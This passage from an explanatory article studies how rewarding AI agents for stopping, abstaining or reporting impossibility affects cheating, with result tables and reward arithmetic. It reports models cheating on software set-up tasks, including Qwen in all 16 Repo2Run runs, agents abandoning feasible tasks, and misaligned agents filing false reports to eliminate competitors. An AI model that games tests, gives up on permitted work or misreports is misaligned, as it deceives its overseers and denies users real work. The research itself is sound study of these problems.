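| Reporting tool and general policy | 16 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Policy that also forbids replacement packages | 14 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| The same policy and reporting tool | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Direct rule in the prompt, reporting tool and automatic stop after a report | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The tool had no effect on its own, because neither model used it. An explicit rule helped much more when the agent also had a clear way out. With only the direct rule in its prompt, Qwen cheated in 3 runs and kept working until it reached the step limit in the other 13.

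The strongest combination did not carry over easily to other software. In an existing set-up agent called Repo2Run, Qwen still cheated in all 16 runs. It stopped only after Matter changed how it issued commands and replaced Repo2Run's prompt with one that emphasized passing the tests less. Strong pressure to succeed can evidently outweigh permission to give up.

OpenAI has also trained models to confess to misbehaviour. Gomez notes that this requires further reinforcement learning and that a confession comes after the act. Confessions could therefore help developers find cheating, but not prevent harm from a failed gamble.

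### If stopping pays too well

The main objection to rewarding agents for stopping is that they may give up too early or falsely call a task impossible. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing a task. A reckless shortcut works 60% of the time but causes harm 2% of the time, for which the agent loses 10. The shortcut's expected reward is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If careful work can't succeed, any reward for stopping above 0.4 makes stopping better than the shortcut. But if careful work has a 45% chance of success, a reward for stopping above 0.45 makes the agent abandon a task it should attempt. A single reward for stopping that suits both cases must be between 0.40 and 0.45.

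If careful work has only a 30% chance of success, no reward for stopping will make the agent choose careful work, because the shortcut is already worth more. The developer has to make the shortcut less attractive, for example by raising the penalty for harm above 15.

Zhang and colleagues trained search agents whose behavior depended on the size of the reward. The agents no longer collapsed when they had first learned from worked examples.

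| Reward for abstaining | Abstained | Right, out of all questions | Right, out of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 55.2% | 55.9% |
| 0.2 | 23.9% | 48.8% | 64.9% |
| 0.4 | 33.8% | 46.9% | 70.8% |
| 0.6 | 42.1% | 43.8% | 75.0% |
| 0.8 | 44.1% | 42.6% | 74.7% |

A reward of 0.2 for abstaining made the agents' answers more reliable but lowered the share of questions they got right by 6.4 percentage points. The drop was smaller when the researchers raised the reward on questions that an earlier version of the agent had usually got wrong, and cut it whenever the agent abstained more than expected. With their best setting, the agent abstained on 19.2% of questions and got 52.9% of all questions right, and 66.2% of the answers it gave were correct.

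The reward for reporting that a task is impossible can be larger if the report is checked. Suppose a true report earns 0.5 and a false one earns nothing if a check catches it. An agent with a 45% chance of succeeding by careful work will then keep trying if checks catch more than 10% of false reports. If its chance is 30% and the shortcut is no longer attractive, checks must catch more than 40%. A penalty of 1 for each false report caught would lower these thresholds to about 3% and 13%.

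But such a penalty can make the gamble worthwhile again. Suppose the developer checks every report, and an agent is 90% sure that its task is impossible. The agent expects 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35 from stopping, which is less than the 0.4 it expects from the shortcut. The developer could avoid this by punishing deliberate lies more than honest mistakes, if it can tell them apart.

During training, *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for abstaining only when none of its attempts at the same question is right. If any attempt is right, abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer. *KARL* also begins by training the model partly on right answers alone, so that it learns what it can do before it learns to abstain. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of factual questions.

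| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| 1, 0 and −1, as in TruthRL | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

KARL recovered some of the right answers that TruthRL's reward had lost, but it still produced far fewer than the right-or-wrong reward did. The check is also imperfect, because a model that gets a question right 10% of the time will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time, and training will then reward it for giving up.

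*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a more gradual version. It adds 1 − 2p to the training signal for abstaining, where p is the share of the model's answers to that question that were right. This encourages abstention when most answers are wrong and discourages it when most are right. In a single training run, the gradual version beat the fixed reward on only 17 of 31 sets of questions.

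Giving up too early is mainly a danger when developers train a model to abstain. An agent that is only given permission to stop is more likely to continue for too long. Gomez cites work by Luo and colleagues in which most of 13 models stopped in fewer than half of the tasks they could not complete. In Matter's experiments, agents that could report failure also worked on a setup task that was possible. They completed it in all eight runs of every condition and never reported it as impossible. However, the test was small, the control task was easy, and the agents received no reward for stopping.

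False reports may become more common when agents can gain from them. Gomez describes a study by Ye and Steinhardt in which misaligned agents filed false reports to eliminate their competitors. In such settings, the recipient has to verify a report before rewarding the agent that sent it.
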